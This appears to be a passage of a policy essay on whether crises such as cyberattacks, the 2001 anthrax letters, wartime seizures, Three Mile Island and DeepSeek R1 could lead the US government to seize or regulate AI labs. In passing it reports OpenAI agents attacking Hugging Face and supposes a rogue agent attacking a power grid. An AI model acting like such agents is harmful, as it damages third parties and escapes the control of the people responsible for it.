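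The powers had an early test in September and October 2022, when hackers stole the records of millions of customers from the telecom company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. In February 2023 Claire O'Neil, then minister for home affairs, said the law had been "bloody useless" in both cases, according to UNSW's *Australia to overhaul cyber security laws* (2023). The law was meant mostly for attacks that threatened to stop a service, but these attacks exposed people's data while the services kept running.

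In 2024 Australia's Parliament extended the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act to more systems that store sensitive business data. It also widened the government's powers to demand information and give orders to cover any serious incident, including natural disasters. The power to intervene directly still applies only to cyber incidents, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)*. Australia also took measures common among other governments, sanctioning a Russian man over the Medibank hack and passing a law that requires companies to report ransom payments.

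The government also has a separate power to order companies to reduce security risks before an incident happens. In March 2026, the Department of Home Affairs conceded in *Proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* that this power is hard to use against urgent threats, because the minister must first obtain a formal adverse assessment from the domestic intelligence agency and rule out every other regulatory system. Slay's *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) found that enforcement of the act was weak and that most respondents thought it unprepared for emerging threats, including attacks that use AI. It recommended considering earlier intervention. The changes the government proposed in July include a duty on related companies to cooperate, rules for managing suppliers' cyber risks, and exemptions for firms that already meet equivalent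 rules (Allens, *SOCI Act 2.0*, 2026).

The Australian power has limited relevance to a state AGI program because it gives the government temporary control over a victim's computers but no say in what an AI company develops. Global Shield Australia argues that the act doesn't properly cover data centers that train and host frontier models, and that it will eventually need to cover the models themselves. Even then, Australia could act only on systems within its reach, and the leading developers are in the United States and China.

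### Why governments did not seize companies

One explanation is that the damage was reversible, though this seems to matter mainly when an attack stops a service people depend on. Colonial's fuel was flowing again within a week, and the shipping company Maersk, one of NotPetya's largest victims, reinstalled 45,000 computers in ten days. A government would struggle to organize a takeover before most of the damage had been fixed. But nobody can recover the secrets lost in the SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon attacks or the medical records stolen from Medibank, and those thefts did not lead to seizures either.

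The attackers were also mostly foreign, which helped because governments could respond with sanctions and indictments without blaming the companies involved. This is only part of the explanation, since officials did blame some victims. Colonial's attackers got in through an old account without multi-factor login, and the TSA regulated the whole pipeline industry within three weeks. None of these cases involved an attack by a large domestic company, so they don't show how a government would treat such a company.

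The third explanation is that private firms had the skills needed for recovery. FireEye found the SolarWinds breach, Colonial hired outside specialists, and a young British researcher slowed WannaCry by registering a web address that the worm checked before it spread. A ministry that took over a pipeline company would still need the company's engineers. Australia also fits this explanation, because Pezzullo believed that his government had capabilities that companies lacked and asked for the power to use them. Parliament limited that power to cases where the company couldn't or wouldn't act. The FBI has done something similar on a small scale. In April 2021, with a court's permission but without asking the owners first, it entered hundreds of privately owned email servers and deleted tools that hackers had left there.

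Existing legal authority explains the differences between government responses much better than the severity of the attacks does. The TSA could act against pipeline operators within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack because it already had the power to do so. CISA had no such power over the wider economy, and its reporting rule has taken years. NotPetya did far more economic damage than the Colonial attack, though mostly outside the United States, and it led to no comparable American rules.

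### Where an AI-enabled attack could differ

Franco argues that AI could cause crises in many regions at once. American disaster response depends on unaffected areas sending help to affected ones, and this system would fail if every area needed help. Recovery would also take longer if thousands of companies were competing for the same few specialists. A government that has left recovery to the private sector because that approach usually works would then have less reason to continue it.

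Blame could also shift to the developer. Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's Claude for much of an espionage campaign in 2025, but no foreign government was behind the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Sanctions are no use against an American company's own agents. The company can shut down a model that runs on its servers, though, which nobody could do to NotPetya once it had spread. If officials thought a company was too slow to act, they would have a strong reason to seek a power over AI developers similar to Australia's intervention power, which would combine restriction with temporary state control.

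An attack could also push a government to accelerate AI development. If finding and fixing vulnerabilities fast enough required a frontier model, officials would want priority access to it, and Title I of the Defense Production Act might let them demand it. The executive order of June 2026 already directs the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse that coordinates scanning for software flaws. Helping defenders in an emergency falls far short of directing research toward AGI, but a government that came to depend on one lab's model might find it hard to give up its influence over that lab afterwards.

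Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so if attackers used one, no developer could switch it off. A government would then probably fall back on sanctions and security standards. Franco claims that some Chinese open-weight models now have hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos.

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, proposed making AI the 17th critical infrastructure sector in the United States, with CISA as the lead agency. The sector would cover frontier models and their weights, as well as the chips and data centers they depend on (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argue that so many services rely on a handful of models that one attack could spread across several sectors.

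Designation would mostly bring labs help, often free, including incident response, security software and threat intelligence. It would not give officials the power to enter a lab's systems or stop a model. It also might not require labs to report their own models' attacks on other firms, because the proposed reporting rule puts that duty on the company that experiences the incident.

Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to eventually count as critical infrastructure, perhaps within the existing information technology sector. He also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken on more prominent roles under Trump.

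## The 2001 anthrax letters and the growth of biodefense

Governments responded to the major cyberattacks mostly with rules and sanctions. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, Congress made dangerous germs harder to obtain, but the US government also spent tens of billions of dollars on defenses against biological weapons, and much of that work involved handling the same germs. The anthrax letters are probably the closest precedent for a small act of AI misuse drawing the US government into AI development.

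### The letters and the search for a sender

Two letters postmarked September 18, 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, carried anthrax spores to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw and the New York Post. Two more, postmarked October 9, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Another probably reached American Media, a tabloid publisher in Florida, but nobody found it, so the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts four or possibly five letters.

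Robert Stevens, a photo editor at American Media, died on October 5. The letters infected 22 people. Eleven of them had inhaled the spores, and five of those 11 died, including two postal workers in Washington. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. The Postal Service closed two contaminated sorting centers and did not reopen the second until March 2005, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010).

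The letters were dated 09-11-01 and ended with "Allah is great", which made them look like the work of Islamist terrorists. In late October ABC News reported that tests had found bentonite, an additive it associated with Iraq's weapons program. The White House denied the report. By November the FBI was publicly leaning toward a lone American as the sender. Secretary of State Colin Powell still held up a vial and recalled the letters when he made the case against Iraq at the UN Security Council in February 2003, though he did not claim that Iraq had sent them. The Department of Justice later acknowledged that in the early years its investigators did not know whether they were looking for a state, a terrorist group or one person.

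Investigators looked at more than 1,000 people. In August 2002 the public learned that one of them was Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher who was innocent and later won a settlement of about $5.8 million from the government. By 2007 new genetic tests had linked the spores to a single flask, labeled RMR-1029, that the microbiologist Bruce Ivins had created and kept at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010 after finding that Ivins had acted alone (*Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*).

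Prosecutors proposed that Ivins acted partly because his life's work on anthrax vaccines "appeared destined for failure, absent an unexpected event". Their theory, which no court ever tested, implies that he wanted an attack to revive interest in biodefense. The letters did revive that interest.

At the FBI's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the bureau's science and reported in February 2011. The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax and that genetic similarities between the letters and the flask were consistent with the FBI's conclusion. But according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the data did not rule out other sources, and the FBI had not fully explored alternatives such as parallel evolution, in which separate cultures develop the same mutations. Samples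 from an unnamed overseas site had also given inconsistent signs of the Ames strain, and the committee wanted them re-examined.

The committee found silicon in the spores but no evidence that anyone had added it to make the powder spread better, which counts against the theory of a sophisticated foreign weapon. It took no position on Ivins's guilt and did not assess the police evidence, such as the records of his late hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. An insider remains the most likely culprit, based on circumstantial evidence that was never presented to a jury.

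### The money

Fiscal year 2002 began on October 1, 2001, three days before officials announced the first anthrax diagnosis. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS 2004) reported spending $294 million on biodefense in fiscal year 2001 and $3 billion in 2002. Its figures for later years also include the new Department of Homeland Security. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson 2013) uses a wider count that covers nine departments and agencies but excludes programs only for soldiers and money only for pandemic flu.

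| Fiscal year | HHS count | Sell and Watson count |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $0.29 billion | |
| 2002 | $3.0 billion | |
| 2003 | $4.4 billion | |
| 2004 | $5.2 billion | |
| 2001–2005 together | | $24.4 billion |
| 2006 | | $5.8 billion |
| 2007 | | $5.5 billion |
| 2008 | | $5.5 billion |
| 2009 | | $8.2 billion |
| 2010 | | $5.7 billion |
| 2011 | | $5.7 billion |
| 2012 | | $5.6 billion |
| 2013 (estimate) | | $5.9 billion |
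| 2014 (request) | | $6.7 billion |

The high figure for 2009 includes $2.2 billion in advance funding for Project BioShield. Otherwise, spending stayed roughly level for years after the jump, even though nobody repeated the attack.

The anthrax letters only partly explain the growth in counterterrorism spending, because they arrived a week after September 11 and Congress would have spent heavily anyway. They better explain why so much of the money went to biodefense. In November 2001, for example, the Department of Health and Human Services ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine, which the hijackings alone gave it no reason to buy.

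Drug companies had little reason to make an anthrax or smallpox vaccine, since the only likely customer was the government and it might never buy. To assure them of a buyer, Congress created Project BioShield in July 2004, with $5.6 billion over ten years to purchase vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The government paid for most of an order only when the company delivered, which worked badly for small companies. VaxGen won the first big contract, worth $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, then ran into technical trouble, and the government canceled the contract in December 2006.

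The same month, Congress set up the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies earlier, during the expensive stage between a promising experiment and a finished product. By 2008 the Bush administration was asking Congress to more than double BARDA's budget, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008).

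Funding for biodefense research at the National Institutes of Health grew from $53 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2004, and the agency was paying for 11 new high-security laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *Bush administration catalogs biodefense gains, promises more*. High-security laboratories are rated biosafety level 3, for agents that can spread through the air and cause serious or lethal infections, or level 4, for the most dangerous agents, which may have no treatment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found five level 4 laboratories from before 2001 and another ten that were new or planned by 2007. Its 2009 report counted fewer, with seven in operation and 13 expected once construction finished. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) counted 1,495 registered level 3 and 4 laboratories in 2010, up from 1,362 in 2008,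 and dated the start of the expansion to the 1990s.

In December 2008, a congressional commission on weapons of mass destruction counted nearly 15,000 people with permission to handle the most dangerous biological agents. The number in 2001 is unknown because before then the government had not required laboratories to register the agents they held.

### The locks

The restrictions began earlier, after the white supremacist Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail in 1995. A 1996 law required the government to list dangerous "select agents" and regulate their shipment, but laboratories that already had anthrax could keep it without reporting it.

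The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people, including felons and citizens of countries the United States considered sponsors of terrorism, from possessing select agents. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 then required every laboratory that held select agents to register and accept inspections, and the FBI to check everyone with access. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended Texas A&M University's select agent research because the university had failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease. The university paid a $1 million penalty.

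It is not clear that any of these rules would have stopped Ivins, who had a lawful job, a clean record and authorized access to the lab. The government addressed the risk from such insiders much later, when an executive order of July 2010 led to new rules in October 2012. These identify the most dangerous agents and require employers to assess the reliability of staff before and after they start handling them. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program (2025) denied access to 18 people and made 196 inspection visits.

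Controls outside this program are weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes no other general federal laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties, and notes that federal policies mostly do not cover privately funded research.

### How five deaths produced both

Officials were reacting to the next attack they feared. A few grams of powder had shut down part of Congress, and a competent enemy with smallpox could do far worse. This fear didn't depend on who had sent the letters, and Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, the Bioterrorism Act, BioShield and the law creating BARDA before the FBI had traced the spores to Ivins's flask. When the culprit turned out to be an American from the government's own defense program, the biodefense budget hardly changed.

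Developing defenses also requires the pathogen, because researchers have to expose animals to anthrax to find out whether a vaccine works. This testing became more important when the Food and Drug Administration began approving some drugs on animal evidence alone, in cases where tests on people are not feasible. More vaccine projects therefore meant more laboratories, more stocks of the agent and more people trained to work with it. The access rules made that growth easier to accept, since officials could say that only vetted people would do the work.

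The US government accelerated defensive research and restricted who could handle certain pathogens. As the main customer, it had great influence over what vaccine makers developed, but it did not take over any of them.

### Whether the surge raised the risk

GAO objected that every laboratory has some chance of an accident, however small, so each new one adds to the overall risk. The White House science office disagreed that overall risk had risen and disputed that the number of laboratories had grown. GAO conceded that its count covered only laboratories registered to hold select agents.

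Both sides could be partly right. The expected number of accidents per year is roughly the number of laboratories times the average chance of an accident at each. GAO's count of laboratories rose by about 10 percent from 2008 to 2010, so expected accidents would have fallen if better equipment and training had cut that average chance by more than about 9 percent. But nobody had measured it. GAO's narrower point holds either way, because each extra laboratory adds to the expected total.

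Its accident reports are more persuasive than the arithmetic. Construction workers near a new CDC building with a level 4 laboratory cut a grounding cable, and nobody noticed until the power failed, because local building codes did not require anyone to check. In June 2014 the CDC said that about 75 of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. A month later GAO called oversight "fragmented and self-policing", in the words of Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. But GAO's 2017 testimony, *High-Containment Laboratories*, discusses three later incidents and notes that none made anyone ill.

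GAO had also asked the White House to put one body in charge of working out how many such laboratories the country needs. The National Security Staff refused, saying this would not be in the best interests of national security, and each agency went on building laboratories for its own purposes.

The risk from insiders grows with the number of people who have access, and safer buildings do little to reduce it. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the only deadly anthrax attack in American history came from a defensive laboratory. Critics concluded that the government had responded by giving thousands more people the kind of access he had. They also thought the biodefense money was badly divided. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that, by 2008, less than 2 percent of it had gone to programs to prevent the making and use of biological weapons.

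In March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists raised a separate complaint in an open letter, arguing that biodefense was drawing grants away from bacteria that make far more people sick. NIAID (2005), which funded most of this research, replied that the biodefense money was additional and that its non-biodefense funding had grown by more than 50 percent since 2000. But that other funding also covered HIV and many other diseases, so it could have grown while grants for ordinary bacteria fell.

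Defenders' best reply is that most biodefense spending was also useful for other things. Sell and Watson found that only $13.9 billion of the $78.8 billion budgeted from 2001 to 2014 went to programs with no other purpose. The rest included hospital preparedness and basic research on infectious disease.

American biodefense programs have a decent but mixed record in later epidemics. In 2004 officials listed an Ebola vaccine among the products in development, yet no licensed vaccine existed when Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa from 2014 to 2016. The vaccine that eventually worked came from a Canadian government laboratory, and American biodefense agencies, including BARDA, helped pay for its testing and manufacture. Health workers gave it to about 300,000 people in the Congolese outbreak of 2018 to 2020. A smallpox vaccine that BioShield had paid for became the main vaccine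 against mpox in 2022, although most of the government's earlier supply had expired by then.

BioShield's largest contribution was probably the power the 2004 act gave regulators to authorize unapproved medical products in an emergency. Regulators used this power for the first Covid vaccines in December 2020, eight months before any of them had full approval. BARDA also financed several of the vaccines. But the vaccines depended at least as much on ordinary research on coronaviruses and RNA, and on the billions that Congress provided in 2020, so it is hard to say how much the anthrax letters sped up their arrival. A general program against infectious disease might have delivered many of the same benefits with fewer stocks of anthrax, if Congress had been willing to fund one on that scale.

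### The same pattern with AI

Suppose a few people use a frontier model to help make a toxin or virus that kills a handful of people, a much smaller attack than the one with an AI-designed virus in an exercise by the research organization RAND. If the US government responded as it did after 2001, officials would begin planning for the next attack, by more competent attackers with a better model, long before investigators had determined who was responsible or how much the model had helped.

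The government would then want defenses, and testing them requires models with dangerous capabilities. A team checking whether laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can spot a disguised order needs a model that can disguise one, and a team securing hospital networks needs a model that can break into them. The government would fund such teams, give them versions of the models without the usual safeguards, and build secure computing centers for them to work in. It might also promise to buy defensive tools that have no commercial market, as BioShield did with vaccines. At the same time, it would restrict the most capable models to registered users who had passed a background check, much as Anthropic did with Mythos on its own authority. More people would then have access to unrestricted models, but all of those people would have been vetted.

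The dual-use problem in biodefense applies almost completely to AI, since most of the knowledge that protects a system or a patient can also be used to harm them. The urgency is similar too, because an official who waits for proof risks being blamed for a second attack. Insider risk may be worse with AI, because an insider who steals spores still needs rare skill to grow and dry them, whereas anyone with enough chips can run a model's stolen weights.

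The select agent list is a poor model for regulating AI. Its 60-odd entries change slowly. The Agriculture Department's inspection service, APHIS (2024), removed the three Brucella species that cause brucellosis from the list in a rule that took effect in January 2025, more than 22 years after the Bioterrorism Act. AI companies replace their models within months, so a regulator would have to control whatever passes some test of capability, and keep updating the test. A frontier model may also have millions of ordinary customers, who would all notice if the government restricted access to it, whereas anthrax has almost none.

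The largest difference between biodefense and frontier AI is the source of funding. Biodefense research already depended on public money before 2001, and afterward the government had to create a market for vaccines that hardly anyone else wanted. Frontier AI has customers and investors, so a response like the one to the anthrax letters would mostly supplement private funding with public money for defenses that don't sell. That would speed up one kind of AI work without giving the state a program to build AGI.

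Restricting AI research would be harder for the same reason. In October 2014, a few months after the CDC's anthrax scare, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, a pause that lasted until December 2017. It needed no new law because it was paying for the work. The government could cancel its contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic, but their research would continue with private money. To slow those companies, it would need a licensing law or an order under existing powers that they could fight in court, and either would give it more control over private firms than biodefense required.

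## Earlier US crises that ended in takeover or in regulation

In 1952 the steel industry challenged President Truman's seizure of its mills in court and got them back in under eight weeks. The railroads, however, spent 26 months under federal control during and after the First World War, and the government has screened most airline passengers itself since 2002. After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, the federal government responded with many new regulations but no takeovers.

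### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

After the United States entered World War I in April 1917, freight bound for the Atlantic ports overwhelmed the railroads that served them. The companies set up a Railroads' War Board to run their lines voluntarily as one system, which worked for a while. But they could not borrow on reasonable terms, their workers were threatening to strike, and nobody was sure that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, allowed cooperation on this scale (Cunningham 1929, *Transportation*).

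One alternative to a takeover, according to Financial History (2024), was to suspend most antitrust laws and let the railroads operate as a single organization. Amodei's proposal for AI companies relies on a similar waiver. President Wilson thought the problem went beyond antitrust law. In *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* (1917), he praised the railroad executives' "patriotic zeal" but pointed out that sending freight by the best route took earnings away from some companies, and that a voluntary committee had no power to compensate them. AI labs that agreed to slow down together could face the same problem, since the lab with the best unreleased model would lose the most.

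In August 1916, before the country was at war, Congress put a clause in an Army funding law that let the president take control of transportation systems in wartime. President Wilson used it to take over the railroads on December 26, 1917, and made his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, their director general. More than two million workers came under federal direction, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*. The companies kept their managers and shareholders, and the government guaranteed them their average operating income from the three years before July 1917. The railroads remained privately owned, although people often call the takeover nationalization.

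McAdoo pooled freight cars and terminals, cut duplicate passenger trains and made shippers get permits for nonessential freight. Congestion eased within a few months, and Cunningham found that the railroads carried more traffic in 1918 than in any earlier year. War freight moved faster partly because other customers had to wait. The effect on the railroads' condition is less clear. *Transportation Act of 1920*, Encyclopedia.com's entry on the law that ended federal control, describes them as "in a deplorable condition" when they were returned to their owners, though it mostly blames heavy traffic and neglected maintenance. Cunningham counted about $1.2 billion of capital spending under federal control, so the government may have bought a lot of new equipment while the old track wore out.

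The administration's first bill would have kept the railroads under federal control until Congress ordered otherwise, the International News Service reported in January 1918. Congress instead promised to return them within 21 months of a peace treaty. After the fighting stopped, McAdoo asked for five more years of control, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*. Many railroad workers wanted permanent public ownership, but Wilson and most of the public did not. The Senate then refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles, so Congress had to set a return date itself and chose March 1, 1920. The law that set this date also gave the existing railroad regulator new powers over mergers and closures, which left the companies private but much more tightly regulated.

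### The steel mills, 1952

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on behalf of the United States.

According to the opinions in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the government based Truman's order to seize the steel mills on the president's inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe and did not claim that any statute authorized the order. It dismissed the seizure procedure then in the Defense Production Act as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." Truman reported the seizure to Congress twice, and Congress did nothing. On June 2 the Court ruled against him, six to three. The steelworkers then struck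 for 53 days.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that only Congress could authorize such a seizure. Lawyers more often cite a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought that a president's power depends on what Congress has done:

- **Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate. Courts will presume that the act is valid.
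- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president has only his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Congress's inaction may invite him to act, and the result will probably depend more on events than on legal theory.
- **Congress has opposed the act, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is "at its lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

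Jackson thought Truman had acted against Congress's will, because three policies already covered the seizure of private property and Truman had followed none of them. In 1947, Congress had also rejected an amendment that would have allowed emergency seizures in labor disputes. Jackson's framework has influenced decisions from the Nixon era to the War on Terror, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion*.

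### An order to seize an AI company

If a president ordered the Commerce Department to take over an AI lab after a devastating attack, without a new law, government lawyers would probably argue that the order fell in the zone of twilight, since Congress has never said whether a president may seize an AI company. The lab would answer that Congress has dealt with seizing companies in general. Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire in 1953 but kept a narrower power in the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in the US Code. That law lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses or fails to fill a compulsory order for military goods. Justice Tom Clark named it as one of the procedures Truman should have followed.

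A president who seized an AI lab without using the 1948 law would be in much the same position as Truman. Using it would require persuading a court that an AI model counts as the kind of article or material the law covers. Even then, the president would control a facility only to fill a particular order, which is much less than controlling the lab's research.

A court could uphold a seizure in a bad enough emergency. Justice Harold Burton, who voted against Truman's steel seizure, wrote that the Court was not deciding what a president could do about "an imminent invasion or threatened attack". Clark believed that where Congress has set no procedure, the president's power depends on how grave the situation is. The three dissenters would have upheld the seizure. Five of the nine justices therefore either accepted emergency seizures or left room for them. I think a court might well allow the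 government to hold a data center for a few days to stop a rogue agent that was attacking the power grid. It would be much less likely to let a president keep a lab for years to build AGI, because Congress would have had plenty of time to pass a law.

The ruling also offers an AI company less protection than it gave the steelmakers. A judge blocked the steel seizure after three weeks. An appeals court put that decision on hold, but the companies eventually got back mills that worked as before. Officials who held a lab for three weeks could copy its model weights, and they would keep what they had learned even if a court ordered them to delete the copies.

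A president who took over a lab under a statute like the one Wilson used would be acting with his greatest power, though no statute could make the researchers stay. The lab could still argue that he had exceeded the statute or violated its constitutional rights, and it could demand compensation. The amount would be hard to settle because the railroads' formula relied on past income, while investors value AI labs mostly for future profits. A president who used Title I of the Defense Production Act to collect computing power would claim the same authority, but no court has tested the act on AI.

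### Three Mile Island, 1979

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control room instruments showed the valve as closed, so the operators did not realize that the reactor was losing water. They cut back its emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident had no detectable health effects. The average dose to the 2 million people in the area was about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

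The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed every commercial reactor, so it could act without a new law. In July 1979 it ordered Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor to stay shut, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, and the reactor did not restart until 1985. The commission also tightened its requirements for equipment, operator training and emergency planning. Plants had to report significant events immediately, and at least two inspectors would work full-time at each one. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police its members. Most of these changes lasted, although The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes a Republican attack on the stricter regulation in the 1990s.

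Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which often gets the blame for ending reactor construction in the United States. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 42 orders in 1973, 28 in 1974, no more than four in any of the next four years, and none from 1979 to 2003. Utilities canceled 124 reactors through 2003, 53 of them by the end of 1978.

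Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* blames construction costs that had more than doubled, partly because of inflation and partly because of tighter regulation, and slower growth in electricity demand. The average construction time had grown from about seven years in 1970 to 12. The accident may have added to the 71 later cancellations or prevented a recovery, but these other problems persisted, so it is impossible to say how much effect it had. Reactors already under construction kept opening, and the number of operable US reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990. Nuclear output more than doubled over the same period.

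The Three Mile Island accident brought stricter regulation, but most of the collapse in reactor orders came before it. This weakens the case that a similar AI accident would cause the industry to decline, but not that it would bring stricter regulation. An AI industry with strong demand could face similar rules and keep growing.

### Airport screening and the 2008 rescues

Before September 11, 2001, airlines were responsible for screening passengers and usually paid contractors to do it. The contractors paid low wages, and at many large airports the average screener stayed less than a year. All 19 hijackers got past the checkpoints. Federal rules then allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches, so the screeners may have followed the rules, but the contractors still looked like the weak point.

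The Senate voted 100 to 0 in October 2001 to make airport screeners federal employees, while the House preferred private contractors under federal supervision. On November 19, President George W. Bush signed a compromise that mostly followed the Senate bill. The law created the Transportation Security Administration and gave it a year to replace the contractors at nearly every airport, which the agency did by hiring more than 50,000 people. The government took over screening, which the airlines were glad to give up, but the airlines themselves stayed private.

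The law set no date for returning screening to the airlines. It let five airports keep private screeners under federal supervision as a trial, and about 20 airports now use them. Federal employees have not clearly done the job better. In 2015, undercover investigators reportedly got banned items past federal screeners in 67 of 70 tests.

Financial failure led to state control in September 2008. A federal regulator put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee mortgages, into conservatorship under a law that Congress had passed less than six weeks earlier. The regulator ran the companies, but their shareholders kept their shares. Ten days after the conservatorships began, the Federal Reserve used an emergency lending power from 1932 to offer the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in return for a stake of almost 80 percent. AIG's board accepted because the alternative was bankruptcy. The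 government sold its last AIG shares in 2012, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still in conservatorship at the end of 2025. An AI lab that could not repay its debts for data centers might accept similar terms, in which case a president would not need to seize it.

### What separates takeover from regulation

| Crisis | Had the service stopped? | Private operator | Congress | Could the state run it? |
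|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Badly congested | Capable, but could not coordinate | Authorized control in advance | Yes, with the companies' managers |
| Steel | Hours from a strike | In a wage dispute | Did not authorize seizure | Yes, with the companies' managers |
| Three Mile Island | One plant had | Poorly prepared | Had already created a regulator | Possibly |
| Airport screening | Flights grounded for about two days | Looked like the weak point | Passed a law within ten weeks | Yes, after mass hiring |
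| 2008 rescues | Close to collapse | Out of money | Authorized conservatorship, not the AIG stake specifically | Yes, with existing staff |

A service shutdown does not by itself lead to a government takeover, as the Colonial Pipeline case showed. Wilson took over the railroads only after they had tried for months to solve the congestion themselves.

Blame doesn't reliably predict takeover either. Wilson praised the railroad executives and still took control of their companies, while the owner of Three Mile Island kept its plant after its operators made serious mistakes. Whether rules can fix the problem probably matters more. The NRC could order better valves and training, but no safety rule would have made rival railroads share their earnings. Airport screening is less clear-cut, because half of Congress thought stricter supervision of contractors would be enough.

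Authorization from Congress made the biggest difference to whether control lasted. Congress had authorized the railroad and airport screening takeovers, which survived, but not Truman's steel seizure, which failed. The AIG rescue relied on a much broader reading of an old law, but AIG had agreed to the rescue.

The ability to run a service seems necessary for a state takeover, but it does not make one likely. The federal government already ran reactors in 1979 through the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, but it did not take over Three Mile Island. Government operation did not guarantee safety either. In 1985 all five of the authority's active reactors shut down under regulatory pressure, and four stayed shut for at least three years.

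If an AI accident left the lab's services running and had a cause that rules could fix, the response would probably look more like the one to Three Mile Island than the one to the railroad crisis. But frontier AI has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so Congress would probably have to pass a law for either lasting regulation or a lasting takeover, which removes one of regulation's main advantages.

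A war that suddenly required several companies' computing power would be closer to the railroad case. The government could pool data centers much as McAdoo pooled freight cars, pay the owners and keep their engineers at work. Building a better model would be harder because it depends on a small number of researchers, who could resign. A government that wanted a state AGI program would need many of them to cooperate.

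## Washington's reaction to DeepSeek R1 and the case of a rival's breakthrough

A rival's technical advance does no immediate damage, so a government that responds to one is acting on a guess about what comes next. The closest example in AI came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a small fraction of the cost. Washington urged American companies to build faster, kept DeepSeek off government devices and spent the rest of the year arguing over which chips China could buy, but it did not start a state AGI program.

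### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Anyone could download its weights, and the license put almost no limits on their use. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, rates R1's reasoning as on par with that of o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

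DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by rewarding it mainly for correct final answers, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's score on a math competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added more conventional training to produce R1. DeepSeek published its method for anybody to copy, while OpenAI had kept its own secret.

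The famous cost figure of about $5.6 million is for V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and left out the cost of all earlier research and experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta had used 30.84 million hours on better chips for a comparable model, Llama 3.1.

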